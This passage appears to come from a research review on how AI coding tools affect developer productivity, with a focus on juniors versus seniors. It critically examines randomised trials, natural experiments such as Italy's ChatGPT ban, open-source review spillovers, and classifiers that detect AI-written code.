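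The developers predicted how long each task would take reasonably well, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they misjudged the effect of AI. That effect is hard to judge from experience because nobody does the same task both with and without AI. Some developers also found work with AI less tiring, and it is easy to mistake less tiring work for faster work.

However, people do not always overestimate how much AI helps them. In the Upwork trial, programmers who had used Copilot guessed that it made them 35% more productive, well below the measured 55.8%. The control group, which had only watched a one-minute video about Copilot, also guessed 35% when asked how much it would have helped them. This suggests that people's estimates depend more on what they expect of the tool than on what happened when they used it.

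The problem has persisted as the tools have improved. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast because of AI. Respondents estimated a smaller gain in the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times, because some of the additional tasks matter little. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. METR suspects this is because they knew about its earlier finding, though their work may also differ from other people's.

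Surveys are therefore a poor way to compare the gains of juniors and seniors. If one group overestimates AI's help more than the other, a survey will show a difference in gains even if there is none.

### Developers who no longer want to work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, using the same design with 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. By then many of the participants were using coding agents such as Claude Code. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) warned in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the trial's data were unreliable.

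METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task time by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the original group of sixteen (confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the 47 new developers (15% less to 9% more). Neither result is statistically significant. The original group's estimate changed from 19% more time to 18% less, although *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, states that it was essentially unchanged. Part of the change may reflect which developers returned.

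METR believes that the true savings were larger, mainly because developers did not want to risk having to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for this reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take twenty hours by hand but two with AI.

For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it cuts the total from 20 hours to 16, a saving of 20%. If the developer keeps three of those four tasks out of the trial, the remaining seven take 14 hours without AI and 13 with it, and the measured saving is only 7%.

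Other changes also made the data less reliable. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more developers from taking part. Some participants ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, and could not say how long any one task had taken. Some never finished the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none.

The same bias may have affected the original trial to a lesser extent. One participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI (*I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*). If others did the same, the 19% slowdown is somewhat overstated, although it still describes the tasks the developers submitted.

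*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of the second trial, estimated a time saving of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. So the developers could tell to some degree which tasks suited AI, which makes it more likely that the tasks they withheld were ones with large savings.

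METR's participants had a median of ten years' experience, so the second trial, like the first, cannot compare them with beginners. The bias it uncovered would also distort such a comparison. If juniors rely on AI more and refuse more often to work without it, a trial will lose more of the juniors who gain most, and will understate juniors' gains relative to seniors'. It will overstate those relative gains if seniors refuse more often.

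### The size of trial that a comparison needs

Randomisation makes the trials good evidence that Copilot raised output on average. Comparing the effect between two groups is much less precise, because each group is smaller and the difference carries the errors of both estimates. At Microsoft, the preferred estimate is 33 points higher for juniors than for seniors. The p-value of 0.13 implies a standard error of about 22 points for this difference, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 10 points in favour of seniors to 76 in favour of juniors.

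A trial with that much noise would usually detect a difference between juniors and seniors only if it were at least about 60 points. Detecting a 20-point difference as reliably would take about nine times as many developers, or some 14,000. Much of the noise comes from week-to-week variation in developers' output. Microsoft's developers completed no pull requests in 63% of weeks, and occasionally one completed hundreds in a week.

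Pooling the published results does not solve the problem, because so few studies look at the same aspect of productivity. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review, draws no general conclusion for this reason, though it concludes that juniors appear to benefit more from AI. For seniors, the studies it reviews variously report smaller gains, no significant effect, a loss, or gains for experienced developers only, as in the *Science* study.

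METR's method of randomising tasks needs far fewer people because it compares each developer's work with and without AI. Applying it to juniors and seniors at the same company would be the most efficient way to settle the question. But it requires developers to do half their work without AI, which they have become unwilling to do.

The trials also tested tools that few developers would now choose, and newer tools may have quite different effects. The company experiments used Copilot as it was in 2022 and 2023, when it only completed code, and the Google trial used features from the summer of 2024. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared software firms that adopted AI at different times between 2021 and early 2026. Coding assistants raised the number of pull requests by 5%, which was not statistically significant, and agents raised it by 23%. The firms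 chose when to adopt, so this is weaker evidence of cause than a trial, but it suggests that the average gain from code completion is a poor guide to the gain from agents. The effects on juniors and on seniors could differ just as much between the two kinds of tool.

METR has since run an experiment that nobody has a reason to refuse, because everyone gets to use AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. They were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 model or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. The experiment did not measure how much either model adds to what a developer could do without AI.

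## Natural experiments: sudden changes in who had access

Developers can decline to join a trial that makes them work without AI, but they don't control whether a government blocks a tool or a company gives it to them free. Economists call such events natural experiments. If access changes for reasons unrelated to developers' plans and their output changes at the same time, the tool is the likely cause, because the change can't be the result of developers choosing to start using it during a busy period.

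Researchers still need a comparison group. They usually know who had access to a tool but not who used it, so most of their results are intention-to-treat effects.

### Italy blocks ChatGPT

On Friday 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban in late April. ChatGPT was already unavailable in China and Russia, but Italians had been using it for four months, so researchers could compare their work before and after the ban. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky studied 36,358 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain, comparing the four working days before the ban with the four after it. They stopped on Thursday 6 April because the next day was Good Friday. They used difference-in-differences, with the other three countries as the comparison group and fixed effects for each user.

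Users count as experienced if they opened their GitHub account before 2017, the median year. A "less experienced" user could have been on the site for six years. Most users do nothing in public on a given day, so the main outcomes record whether a user did anything that day. "Any output" means saving a commit, closing an issue or pull request, or publishing a release. The p-values in the table are corrected for the number of tests.

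| Users | Outcome | Average per day | Change after the ban | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | Any output | 23.4% | +1.9 points | 0.18 |
| Less experienced | Closed an issue | 0.9% | −0.2 points | 0.96 |
| Less experienced | Pull request merge ratio | 2.6% | +1.2 points | below 0.01 |
| Experienced | Any output | 22.9% | −0.8 points | 0.96 |
| Experienced | Closed an issue | 2.0% | −0.8 points | 0.11 |
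| Experienced | Pull request merge ratio | 4.7% | −0.3 points | 0.97 |

Less experienced users were active on slightly more days without ChatGPT. The increase was 1.9 percentage points, about 8% of their average, or one more active day in every fifty. Experienced users closed issues on almost 40% fewer days, but the absolute change was small, at one fewer such day in every 130.

The correction matters because Kreitmeir and Raschky tested ten outcomes in four overlapping groups of users, and about four of those forty tests would look significant at the 10% level by chance alone. Before correction, the rise in newer users' output and the fall in issues closed by experienced users were both significant at that level. Neither is after correction, although a narrower measure of newer users' output, which counts only commits and pull requests, is significant with a p-value of 0.085.

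The merge ratio result holds up well. Kreitmeir and Raschky treat the ratio as a measure of quality because it is the share of a user's closed pull requests that projects accepted. But days without a closed pull request count as zero, so the ratio mostly tracks how often a user had anything merged, which also rose by 1.2 points. Another version, the share of newly opened pull requests that were merged, rose by only 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

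One of the researchers' own checks raises a further doubt. They repeated the analysis as if the ban had started a week earlier and found that newer Italian users' merge ratio had fallen by 0.6 points that week, relative to the other countries. If the ratio was unusually low just before the real ban, a return to normal could explain about half of the rise.

A second analysis, which compares people working on the same project, provides some support for the experienced users' loss. In it, experienced users' chance of producing anything on a given day fell from about 1.4% to 1.1% because of the ban. Closing issues often means finding the cause of a bug, and ChatGPT may have helped experienced developers with that routine work.

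The ban was also easy to avoid. A virtual private network, or VPN, makes a user appear to be in another country. Google searches for VPNs in Italy jumped on the first working day after the ban, and use of the hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where its users are, rose by about 9% that week. If many developers kept using ChatGPT, the estimates understate the effect of losing it, so Kreitmeir and Raschky call them a lower bound. The effect on newer users peaked on the second day and then shrank. This could be because people gradually regained access to ChatGPT, but a short burst of activity unrelated to the ban would produce the same pattern.

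VPNs could also distort the comparison by experience if experienced developers were quicker to set them up. Kreitmeir and Raschky think this unlikely because the ban did seem to affect experienced users' work on issues. Their argument is indirect because nobody recorded who used a VPN.

The Copilot trials found that code completion raised output, while this study suggests that a chatbot lowered it for newer users. Both can be right. The ban removed only the chatbot, since Copilot stayed available in Italy, and the chatbot of early 2023 was often wrong about code. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite work by Kabir and colleagues, who found that 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions contained errors and that readers missed these errors 39% of the time. Beginners are the least able to spot them. Still, four days without a tool are weak evidence of the effects of using one for months, and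 newer users may simply have worked more that week. The time between their first and last action of the day grew by about eight minutes, from an average of 51.

### Free Copilot for the maintainers of popular projects

When GitHub began charging $10 a month for Copilot in June 2022, it kept the tool free for maintainers of popular open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. It ranked projects by a secret formula and set a cutoff. Maintainers of projects below the cutoff had to pay or get access another way.

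A project just inside the line is probably much like one just outside it, so their maintainers should differ mainly in what Copilot costs them. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) used this comparison, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, to study developers within 100 ranks of the line. Developers could hardly manipulate the ranking, since they didn't know the formula and GitHub didn't tell them that they qualified.

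Partly for that reason, few developers used it. About 16% of those just inside the line used Copilot at least once in the first year, compared with 10% of those just outside. The average number of days of use rose from 2 to 9.

Hoffmann and colleagues sorted the developers' public activity into coding, such as uploading commits, and project management, such as sorting issues and reviewing other people's pull requests. Developers who fell inside the cutoff for Copilot access devoted 5.4 percentage points more of their activity to coding, from a base of 43%, and 10 points less to project management, from a base of 40%. They uploaded more commits, reviewed fewer pull requests, asked colleagues for fewer reviews and worked with far fewer people. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that Copilot lets developers solve problems they would otherwise have taken to someone else.

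The shift was larger among developers classed as lower in ability, which the study measures in four ways: time on GitHub, followers, achievement badges and how central the person is to a project. When developers are split by time on GitHub, the newer half raised their coding share by 11 points and the longer-standing half by 2.5. Their project management shares fell by 16 and 7 points respectively. All of these developers maintain popular projects, so the "low ability" half would count as senior in most studies. The results are therefore more informative about differences among senior developers than about juniors.

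The estimated 10-point fall in the share of project management is too large to come entirely from developers' own use of Copilot. Only 16% of the developers inside the line used Copilot at all, and if all of them had given up project management completely, the group's average share would have fallen by about 6 points. Some of the shift may come from colleagues on the same project who also got free access, and some from differences between the two groups that have nothing to do with Copilot. Hoffmann and colleagues looked for signs that developers or GitHub had manipulated the ranking and found none, and the results hold when they vary the range of ranks. But a developer's rank is the best that any of his or her projects has reached so far, so people who work on many projects are more likely to fall inside the line.

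The effects also faded. In the third quarter after launch, the coding share was up by about 10% of its base and the project management share was down by 27%. In the second year, the increase settled at around 2.5% and the decrease at around 8%. The data cover only public work, and nearly half of the Copilot use fell in weeks when the developer had no public activity.

A shift towards coding does not necessarily raise the project's output, because if one maintainer stops reviewing pull requests, someone else has to review them or they wait.

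### More code from newcomers, more review for senior developers

Open-source projects let anyone propose a change, but only core developers, who have permission to alter the main version, can accept it. AI makes it easier for outsiders, called peripheral developers, to write a plausible pull request. It does much less to speed up deciding whether the change fits the project. More submissions therefore mean more reviewing for core developers and less time for their own code. Economists call this kind of effect, where one person's use of a tool changes another person's work, a spillover.

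*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) uses the June 2021 trial version of Copilot as a natural experiment. The trial version officially supported only Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Ruby and Go. The paper compares Microsoft-owned projects in those languages with Microsoft-owned projects in seven others, including Java and C++, for a year before and a year after the release. Projects in the supported languages gained 17.7% more lines of code, 4.1% more commits and 4.3% more pull requests.

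Xu and colleagues also found that each pull request needed 2.4% more follow-up commits before the project accepted it. They read this as technical debt, the term for shortcuts in code that cost more to fix later. But developers made these corrections before the code was accepted, so they show reviewers catching problems. The pull requests were also longer, and longer ones need more corrections. The evidence on later maintenance is mixed. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) summarises work by Borg and colleagues, who found no significant difference in how later maintenance went.

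The study's best-known result concerns individuals. Xu and colleagues sorted 1,699 contributors into quarters by their commits in the year before Copilot and called the top quarter core developers. Core developers made 19% fewer commits and 6.5% more reviews after Copilot arrived, while the least active quarter made 43.5% more commits. (The text also says that core developers' commits fell by 42.9% compared with everyone else's. The underlying coefficient corresponds to about 30%.)

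Reviewing probably did not cause the whole fall in commits. By the paper's figures, a core developer did about 10 more reviews a year and made 164 fewer commits, so each additional review would have had to displace about 16 commits to explain the whole fall. The estimates also don't show core developers opening fewer pull requests. For the top quarter, the estimate is a rise of nearly 7%, which is not statistically significant.

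The fall may largely reflect how the groups were formed. People sorted by past output tend to return towards their usual level, and this can show up in the regression as an effect of Copilot, as may have happened with the figures for seniors at Microsoft. It would produce the pattern seen here, where the estimates decline from +43.5% in the least active quarter to +12%, −4% and −19% in the more active quarters.

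A drop in activity among very active developers does not easily explain the rise in reviewing, since they would then review less too. The evidence for that rise is weak (p = 0.086), but core developers also reviewed code in about 5% more projects (p = 0.006). Xu and colleagues could not see who used Copilot, and Microsoft staff and maintainers of popular projects probably had most of the early access. Some of the newcomers' additional code may not have come from AI.

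Song, Agarwal and Wen (2024), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development*, had better data on use. GitHub told them what proportion of each project's contributors used Copilot each month in 2021 and 2022. They compared 4,491 projects whose contributors used it with 3,146 whose contributors did not, and estimated how each Copilot project would have developed without the tool. Merged pull requests rose by 5.9%, but the average time to merge one rose by 8% and the number of comments on each by 6.5%. Projects still gained overall, with 3.5% more pull requests merged within a day.

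Core developers completed more reviews, both in total and per person, which is consistent with Xu and colleagues' findings. But the two studies differ on who gained. Song and colleagues find that core developers' share of merged pull requests rose by 5.4 points, from an average of 83%. Peripheral developers' pull requests took longer to merge relative to the project's average and attracted relatively more comments, often asking for context. This happened even though peripheral developers seemed to use Copilot more and the two groups did not differ in their command of programming languages. Core developers knew the project better, so they could judge how an AI suggestion would fit into it. Similarly, in the *Science* study, newcomers used AI more and gained less.

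The studies disagree partly because they use different measures. Xu and colleagues count commits, which newcomers can produce whether or not anyone accepts their work, while Song and colleagues count only pull requests that passed review. If many of the newcomers' additional commits never reached the main version, peripheral developers could gain in commits but lose ground in accepted pull requests. The studies are closer on pull requests, as neither finds a fall in core developers' own number.

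Song and colleagues' study is less of a natural experiment than the others, because no outside event gave projects access or cut them off. A project enters the Copilot group in the first month when any contributor uses the tool, which is more likely in a month with more contributors, so growth could lead to Copilot use rather than result from it. To guard against this, they also predicted each project's use from whether its contributors' past collaborators elsewhere had adopted Copilot, and found similar results. Their figures for core and peripheral developers are also hard to reconcile. If core developers' share rose by 5.4 points while total merges rose by 5.9%, peripheral developers' merges should have fallen by more than a quarter, yet a separate estimate shows increases for both groups. The share is an average over projects of very different sizes, so it need not match the totals, but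 its exact size deserves little weight.

Both studies predate coding agents, which can increase reviewers' workload much faster than earlier tools. In January 2026, the maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws because AI-generated reports had overwhelmed reviewers.

### Why individual gains can mislead about the team

Suppose two juniors each merge 4 pull requests a week and their senior colleague merges 10. The senior also reviews the juniors' work, and each review takes half as long as writing a pull request. If AI lets each junior submit 6, the senior has to review 12 instead of 8, and the senior's own output falls from 10 to 8.

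Each junior's individual output has risen by 50% and the senior's has fallen by 20%, an average gain of 27% per person. The team's output has risen by only 11%, from 18 to 20. The ratio of the senior's output to a junior's has shrunk from 2.5 to about 1.3. The senior is working as hard as before, and none of the juniors' additional code would have been merged without the senior's reviews, so the 20% fall doesn't show that AI made the senior worse at the job.

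Randomisation does not remove the problem if people in the same team end up in different groups. Suppose one junior gets the tool and the other two people in the team are the control group. The junior's output rises from 4 to 6. The senior does two more reviews and drops to 9, so the control group's output falls from 14 to 13. The trial's estimate of the gain would be about 57 percentage points, the junior's 50% rise plus the control group's 7% fall, although the team's total output rose by less than 6%.

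Spillovers can also lead a trial to understate the benefit. If juniors ask AI instead of a senior colleague, the senior gains time, but a trial that counts the senior as part of the control group misses that gain. Hoffmann and colleagues found a fall in requests for review, which suggests this may happen. Giving access to whole teams at random avoids most of the distortion in either direction. In the Copilot trials, the electronics manufacturer came closest to this by giving teams access in random order, but every team soon had it.

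Extra work for colleagues may help explain why gains look smaller outside the laboratory. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 studies of programmers' productivity and expressed each gain in standard deviations, a measure of how much output normally varies. The average gain was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and only the first differs significantly from zero. In the laboratory, nobody has to review the code or fit it into a project that others depend on. However, the scale exaggerates the contrast, because output varies far more among open-source projects than among people doing the same short exercise, so the same percentage gain looks much smaller in the open-source studies.

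## Detecting AI-written code in GitHub commits

Most trials and natural experiments record who had access to an AI tool, but few record what share of each developer's code it wrote. To measure that share, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise AI-written code and ran it on public GitHub work from 2019 to the end of 2024. This is the *Science* study that found gains only among experienced developers.

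### Training a model to recognise AI-written functions

The study looks at Python functions, which are self-contained blocks of code that each do one job. For the United States, Daniotti and colleagues collected the commits that 100,097 GitHub users made to open-source Python projects. For China, France, Germany, India and Russia, they randomly sampled 2,000 developers per country for each year, 60,000 in all.

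A classifier learns from labelled examples. Nobody had labelled ordinary GitHub code as human or AI, so the researchers built their own examples. The human half consists mainly of functions from 2018, before AI models could write usable code. Programming habits change, so they added later functions from HumanEval, a collection of programming exercises with human-written solutions. In the early version of the study, the human half had about 4,000 functions.

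To make the AI half, they asked a language model to describe in English each human function's purpose, inputs and outputs. A second model read only that description and wrote a new function. This produced pairs of functions that do the same job, one by a person and one by AI, so the classifier couldn't succeed just by learning that people and AI write code for different purposes. They used a different model for each step to keep the AI version from resembling the original too closely.

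The classifier builds on GraphCodeBERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of code. It converts a function into a list of numbers that reflects its words, its comments and how values pass between variables. Daniotti and colleagues trained it to turn those numbers into a probability that AI wrote the function. On functions held back from training, the area under the curve was 0.96, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This means the classifier gives a randomly chosen AI-written function a higher probability than a randomly chosen human-written one 96% of the time.

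The classifier classified 5 million functions from 31 million commits. In the early version, a function counted only if the commit had changed more than 80% of its lines, which excluded old functions with small fixes.

### From flagged functions to a share of code

The share of functions that the classifier flags is not the share that AI wrote, because the classifier misses some AI functions and wrongly flags some human ones. The early version corrects for this as follows:

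share written by AI = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Suppose the classifier correctly flags 90% of AI-written functions and wrongly flags 10% of human-written ones. If it flags 33% of all functions, the estimated AI-written share is (0.33 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10), or 29%. This correction works for averages over many functions, even though the classifier may misclassify individual ones. But it assumes that the classifier errs as often on real projects as on the labelled examples. If it wrongly flagged 15% of human-written functions in real projects, the true share would be 24%.

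People's own code may have drifted since 2018 towards the way AI writes. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared commits without any AI signature in 1,224 projects over three periods. The size and vocabulary of the code changes showed only a weak trend across projects between 2020–21 and 2023–24, but had grown in most projects by 2025–26. The weak early trend is reassuring for a study whose data end in 2024. Anyone repeating the study today would need newer human examples, which are hard to find because few people can now rule out that AI helped.

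Daniotti and colleagues also tested the classifier on code from newer models and from real chatbot conversations. The files they released with the article, *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), list Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, o3 and DeepSeek V3 among the newer models. The classifier still recognised AI code, though somewhat less accurately, and improved when they retrained it on the newer models' output.

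The timing of changes in the results also suggests that the classifier detects AI-written code. According to Complexity Science Hub, the estimated share of AI-written code in the United States rose from about 5% in 2022 to 29% at the end of 2024, the highest of the six countries. The share jumped soon after the preview of Copilot, the launch of ChatGPT and the arrival of GPT-4 and its rivals, and a slow change in human coding style would not produce such jumps.

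### What goes with heavier use

Daniotti and colleagues next ask whether a developer makes more commits in quarters when AI writes more of his or her code. The early version gives the regression as:

log(N(i,q) + 1) = β × s(i,q) + η(i) + τ(q) + ε(i,q)

Here N(i,q) is the number of commits that developer i makes in quarter q, and s(i,q) is the estimated share of the developer's code that AI wrote around that time. η(i) is the developer fixed effect, τ(q) is the quarter fixed effect, which absorbs whatever affects all developers at once, such as holidays, and ε(i,q) is the error term. The coefficient β is roughly the percentage by which commits would rise if AI went from writing none of the code to writing all of it. A developer whose use of AI never changes adds nothing to the estimate of β.

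The 1 inside the logarithm allows for quarters without commits, but it slightly shrinks the measured gains of developers who make few commits. A developer who goes from 5 commits to 6 has a measured gain of about 17% instead of 20%, while one who goes from 50 to 60 has a measured gain of almost 20%.

Moving from no AI use to 29%, the American average at the end of 2024, is associated with 3.6% more commits. For a developer who usually makes 20 commits a quarter, that is less than one extra commit. The estimate is the same for commits that change several files and for those that add new libraries (packages of ready-made code). Both kinds usually take more thought than a small correction, so the gain doesn't seem to come from trivial changes.

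In a regression that separates the two groups, senior-level developers make 6.2% more commits at 29% AI use, and early-career developers show no statistically significant change.

Developers who used AI at the average rate also tried 2.7% more new combinations of libraries, though again only among senior developers. Daniotti and colleagues read this as a sign that AI helps people move into unfamiliar kinds of software. The result holds when they count only the most common libraries or group libraries into 124 broad categories, so it does not depend on AI picking obscure packages.

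However, commits rose by slightly more than new library combinations did, and developers who commit more have more chances to combine libraries. The finding may therefore reflect developers doing more of the same mix of work. The study also counts a library as new to a developer if it had not appeared in their public Python commits, but a senior developer may already know it from paid work.

### Who counts as senior

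Daniotti and colleagues do not state in the article how many years of experience separate early-career from senior-level developers. The early version measures experience from GitHub records that begin in 2011, so everyone who joined before then falls into the top category. The released data store experience as a continuous number, so other researchers can try different cut-offs.

The cut-off for "early-career" could matter a good deal. If it is one or two years on the site, the group will include many students and hobbyists. If it is six or seven, the group will include professionals who lead teams, and a finding that the group gained nothing would be much more surprising.

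AI use falls gradually with time on GitHub, so it doesn't suggest an obvious cutoff for experience. In the early version's estimates, people with three years on the site used AI about as much as newcomers. Use was about 5 percentage points lower after five years, 8 points lower after ten and 10 points lower after thirteen or more. Experience explained less than 1% of the variation in use between developers, so it is almost no help in predicting how much AI a particular developer uses.

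The early version also put the newest users' share at 47% and the longest-standing users' at 36%, compared with 37% and 27% in the published version. Both shares fell by about ten points, but the gap between the groups barely changed, so the gap is probably the more reliable result.

### Why the gap widens in this study

If the same amount of AI use helped everyone equally, newcomers would gain more than seniors because they use it more. The estimate for seniors is 6.2% more commits at 29% use. Scaled to the most experienced developers' 27% use, the gain is 6.2 × 27/29, or about 5.8%. At the newest users' 37%, it would be about 7.9%, and the ratio of senior to junior output would fall by about 2%.

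If newcomers gained nothing, the ratio would rise by 5.8% instead. The gap widens in this study only because AI's effect differs between the groups. To keep pace with seniors, newcomers would need to gain at least 27/37, or 73%, as much from each AI-written function, which would mean about 4.5% more commits at 29% use.

This calculation assumes a linear effect, so that going from 27% to 37% use adds as much as any other ten-point increase. Daniotti and colleagues looked for thresholds and other nonlinear effects and found little evidence of them. The calculation probably overstates the newcomers' potential lead, because 37% and 27% are the rates at the two ends of the experience scale. The early-career and senior groups in the regression are probably broader, so their use would differ by less than ten points.

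The June 2025 preprint drew the opposite conclusion from the same difference in use. It argued that AI should, other things being equal, narrow the gap because newcomers use it more. That assumes AI helps juniors and seniors equally, but the published version estimates the two effects separately and finds that they differ. The estimated average effect also changed. A table in an early supplement implies a gain of about 2% at 29% use, compared with 3.6% in the published article.

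The researchers' public statements are firmer than the article. In the *Science* abstract, they write that their findings "may widen skill gaps", while the summary attached to the released data states that the gap widens. In Corvinus University of Budapest's *Generative AI gives seasoned developers the edge* (2026), Wachs says of the common expectation that AI will lift less experienced workers to the level of senior ones, "We find the opposite". The abstract's wording fits the evidence better, since the study did not randomise AI use.

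### Selective use and the placebo test

Fixed effects cannot correct for developers' choice of when to use AI, which could differ by experience. For example, seniors might turn to AI when they start something new and would write more code anyway, while juniors might turn to it when they are stuck. The regression would then exaggerate seniors' gains and understate juniors', even if the tool helped both equally.

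The early version includes a placebo test that repeats the regression on data from before 2022. Hardly anyone had an AI coding tool then, so nearly all the AI use that the classifier detects in that period is error and should not predict commits. The coefficient was −0.11 with a standard error of 0.09, which is not statistically significant. Its confidence interval, about −0.28 to 0.06, excludes the β of about 0.12 implied by the published result. The main result is therefore unlikely to come from the classifier mistaking the style of busy developers for AI.

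The placebo test cannot detect selective use, because almost nobody could use AI then. It also pools all developers, so it doesn't show whether the classifier's errors affect juniors and seniors differently. Randomised trials avoid the problem of selective use, and the company trials that Cui and colleagues analysed pointed the other way, towards larger gains for juniors.

### Measurement error that may differ by experience

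The study estimates each developer's AI use from about eight functions at a time, so chance alone makes the estimates unreliable. If AI writes 30% of a developer's functions, a sample of eight will contain between one and four AI-written functions almost nine times out of ten. The measured share could then be anywhere from 13% to 50%, even with a perfect classifier.

Such random errors pull the estimated effect towards zero, because many apparent changes in AI use never happened and so could not have changed output. In a test of this in the early version, the estimated effects grew when the sample was increased from a few functions to twenty for the same developers. Daniotti and colleagues also report that correcting for measurement error raises their estimates substantially, and they regard the published figures as lower bounds.

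Their reply is convincing for the average developer, but comparing groups also requires the measurement errors to be about equally large in each. Suppose AI raises everyone's commits by 20% when it writes all the code. If 80% of the measured variation in use is real for seniors but only 40% is for juniors, the estimated effects will be about 16% for seniors and 8% for juniors. Newcomers who write little code could easily have the noisier measure, since their eight functions may span many months in which their habits changed.

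The classifier might also make more mistakes on beginners' code. Beginners often learn from tutorials, as language models do, so their code may look more like AI's. This would inflate beginners' measured AI use and weaken their estimated gains. The released data include a file listing the classifier's predictions, the correct answers and the programmer's experience, so other researchers can check for this.

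### Commits, public projects and data that end in 2024

Commits vary in size, from a single corrected comma to a week's work. Daniotti and colleagues acknowledge that other measures, such as how developers resolve issues or how well they test their code, would capture quality better, and they leave quality to later research. Commit counts also don't measure time saved. A beginner who uses AI to finish the same exercise in half the time and then stops working has gained a good deal but makes no additional commits.

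The study's estimate of AI's economic value depends on the same measure. The researchers calculate that American employers spend $637 billion to $1,063 billion a year on programming work, and 3.6% of that is $23 billion to $38 billion. This assumes the additional commits are worth as much as the others. If AI raised output only in Python, the value would fall to $4 billion to $6 billion.

The sample covers only public Python projects. Daniotti and colleagues respond that most commercial software depends on open-source code, and that their 29% estimate is close to the shares Microsoft and Amazon have reported for their own code. That agreement supports the estimate of AI use but is of little help in judging who gains from it. A newcomer to public GitHub may be a student working alone, while a junior developer at a company has colleagues to review their code and explain mistakes.

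Even so, the study's average gain is smaller than most trials would imply at the same level of AI use. Daniotti and colleagues attribute the difference partly to measurement error and partly to who took part in the trials. If AI mostly benefits senior developers, a trial with many of them will report a larger average gain than a study of everyone on GitHub. This explanation doesn't fit some trials, which found larger gains among less experienced participants.

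The data also stop before coding agents came into wide use. Neffke, another of the researchers, told Complexity Science Hub that AI's economic impact has probably grown since then. But the gap between juniors and seniors could have widened or narrowed as agents took over whole tasks.

### Why "no significant effect" does not mean zero

Daniotti and colleagues suggest the difference arises because senior developers understand AI-written code faster and catch more of its mistakes. This is plausible, but the study did not observe anyone checking code. A result that isn't statistically significant also doesn't rule out a real gain that was too small or too variable to detect.

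The article's text gives no figure for early-career developers, but the other results allow a rough estimate. The overall gain of 3.6% is approximately a weighted average of the two groups' gains. Early-career developers would have gained about 2% if seniors had 40% of the weight, about 1% if seniors had 50%, and slightly below zero if seniors had 60%. These figures are all well below the 4.5% that early-career developers would need to keep pace, so the best estimate points to a widening gap.

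Confidence depends on the margin of error. Suppose the early-career estimate is 1% with a standard error of 2 points. The confidence interval would then run from about −3% to 5%, which includes both a small loss and a gain that matches the seniors'. Finding a significant effect in one group but not the other does not show that the effects differ. Researchers have to test the difference itself, as Cui and colleagues did for Microsoft's juniors and seniors.

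### Detecting the work of coding agents

Coding agents often leave identifying traces in their commits, so some of their work can be detected without a classifier. Some agents commit under their own account, while others add a line to the commit message that names the tool. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for both kinds of trace, as well as for tags in authors' names and the configuration files developers use to instruct agents.

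Khosravani and Mockus found that any single trace of an AI agent, such as its account name, misses most of the agent's activity. By October 2025, they had attributed 850,157 commits to Claude Code, but a search for the agent's own account found only 28,154 of them (3.3%). Which agents appear most active also depends on whether one counts commits or pull requests. OpenAI's Codex opened 814,522 pull requests in a separate dataset covering December 2024 to July 2025, yet Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 commits by it. Projects often squash a pull request into a single commit when they merge it, which removes the agent's signature. Claude Code, which usually commits directly, appeared in only 5,137 pull requests in the same dataset.

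Whether researchers count pull requests or commits also changes what agents appear to do. Devin produces both. Of its labelled pull requests, 45% were for new features and 27% for fixes, while 21% of its labelled commits were for new features and 46% for fixes.

Developers can also switch signatures off. To test whether agents' commits can be detected without them, Horikawa and colleagues removed the signatures from commits in 1,226 projects and trained several detectors to tell agents' commits from people's. The best reached an area under the curve of 0.859. But agents had written only 5.9% of the commits, so even a modest rate of false alarms produced more false alarms than correct detections. For every 1,000 commits, the best detector caught about 29 of the 59 written by agents and wrongly flagged about 59 written by people, so only about a third of its flags were correct.

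Most of the signal came from the commit message. In a typical project, Claude Code's messages were 73 words long, compared with 10 for people's. A detector given only the code changes scored 0.716. When Horikawa and colleagues compared Claude Code's commits with human commits of similar size from the same project and month, their main detector's score fell to 0.543, close to guessing.

These scores are far below the 0.96 in the *Science* study, but the tasks differ. Daniotti and colleagues tested single functions that a model had written from scratch, while an agent's commit may contain several file types and include code that a person has edited. Even so, the gap is a reason to doubt that a detector will do as well on everyday code as on matched pairs.

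Detectors also go out of date. Horikawa and colleagues found that a detector trained without Claude Code examples scored only 0.702 on that agent's commits. For Copilot's agent, the score fell from 0.83 to 0.61 within ten months, as fewer of its commits followed its standard template.

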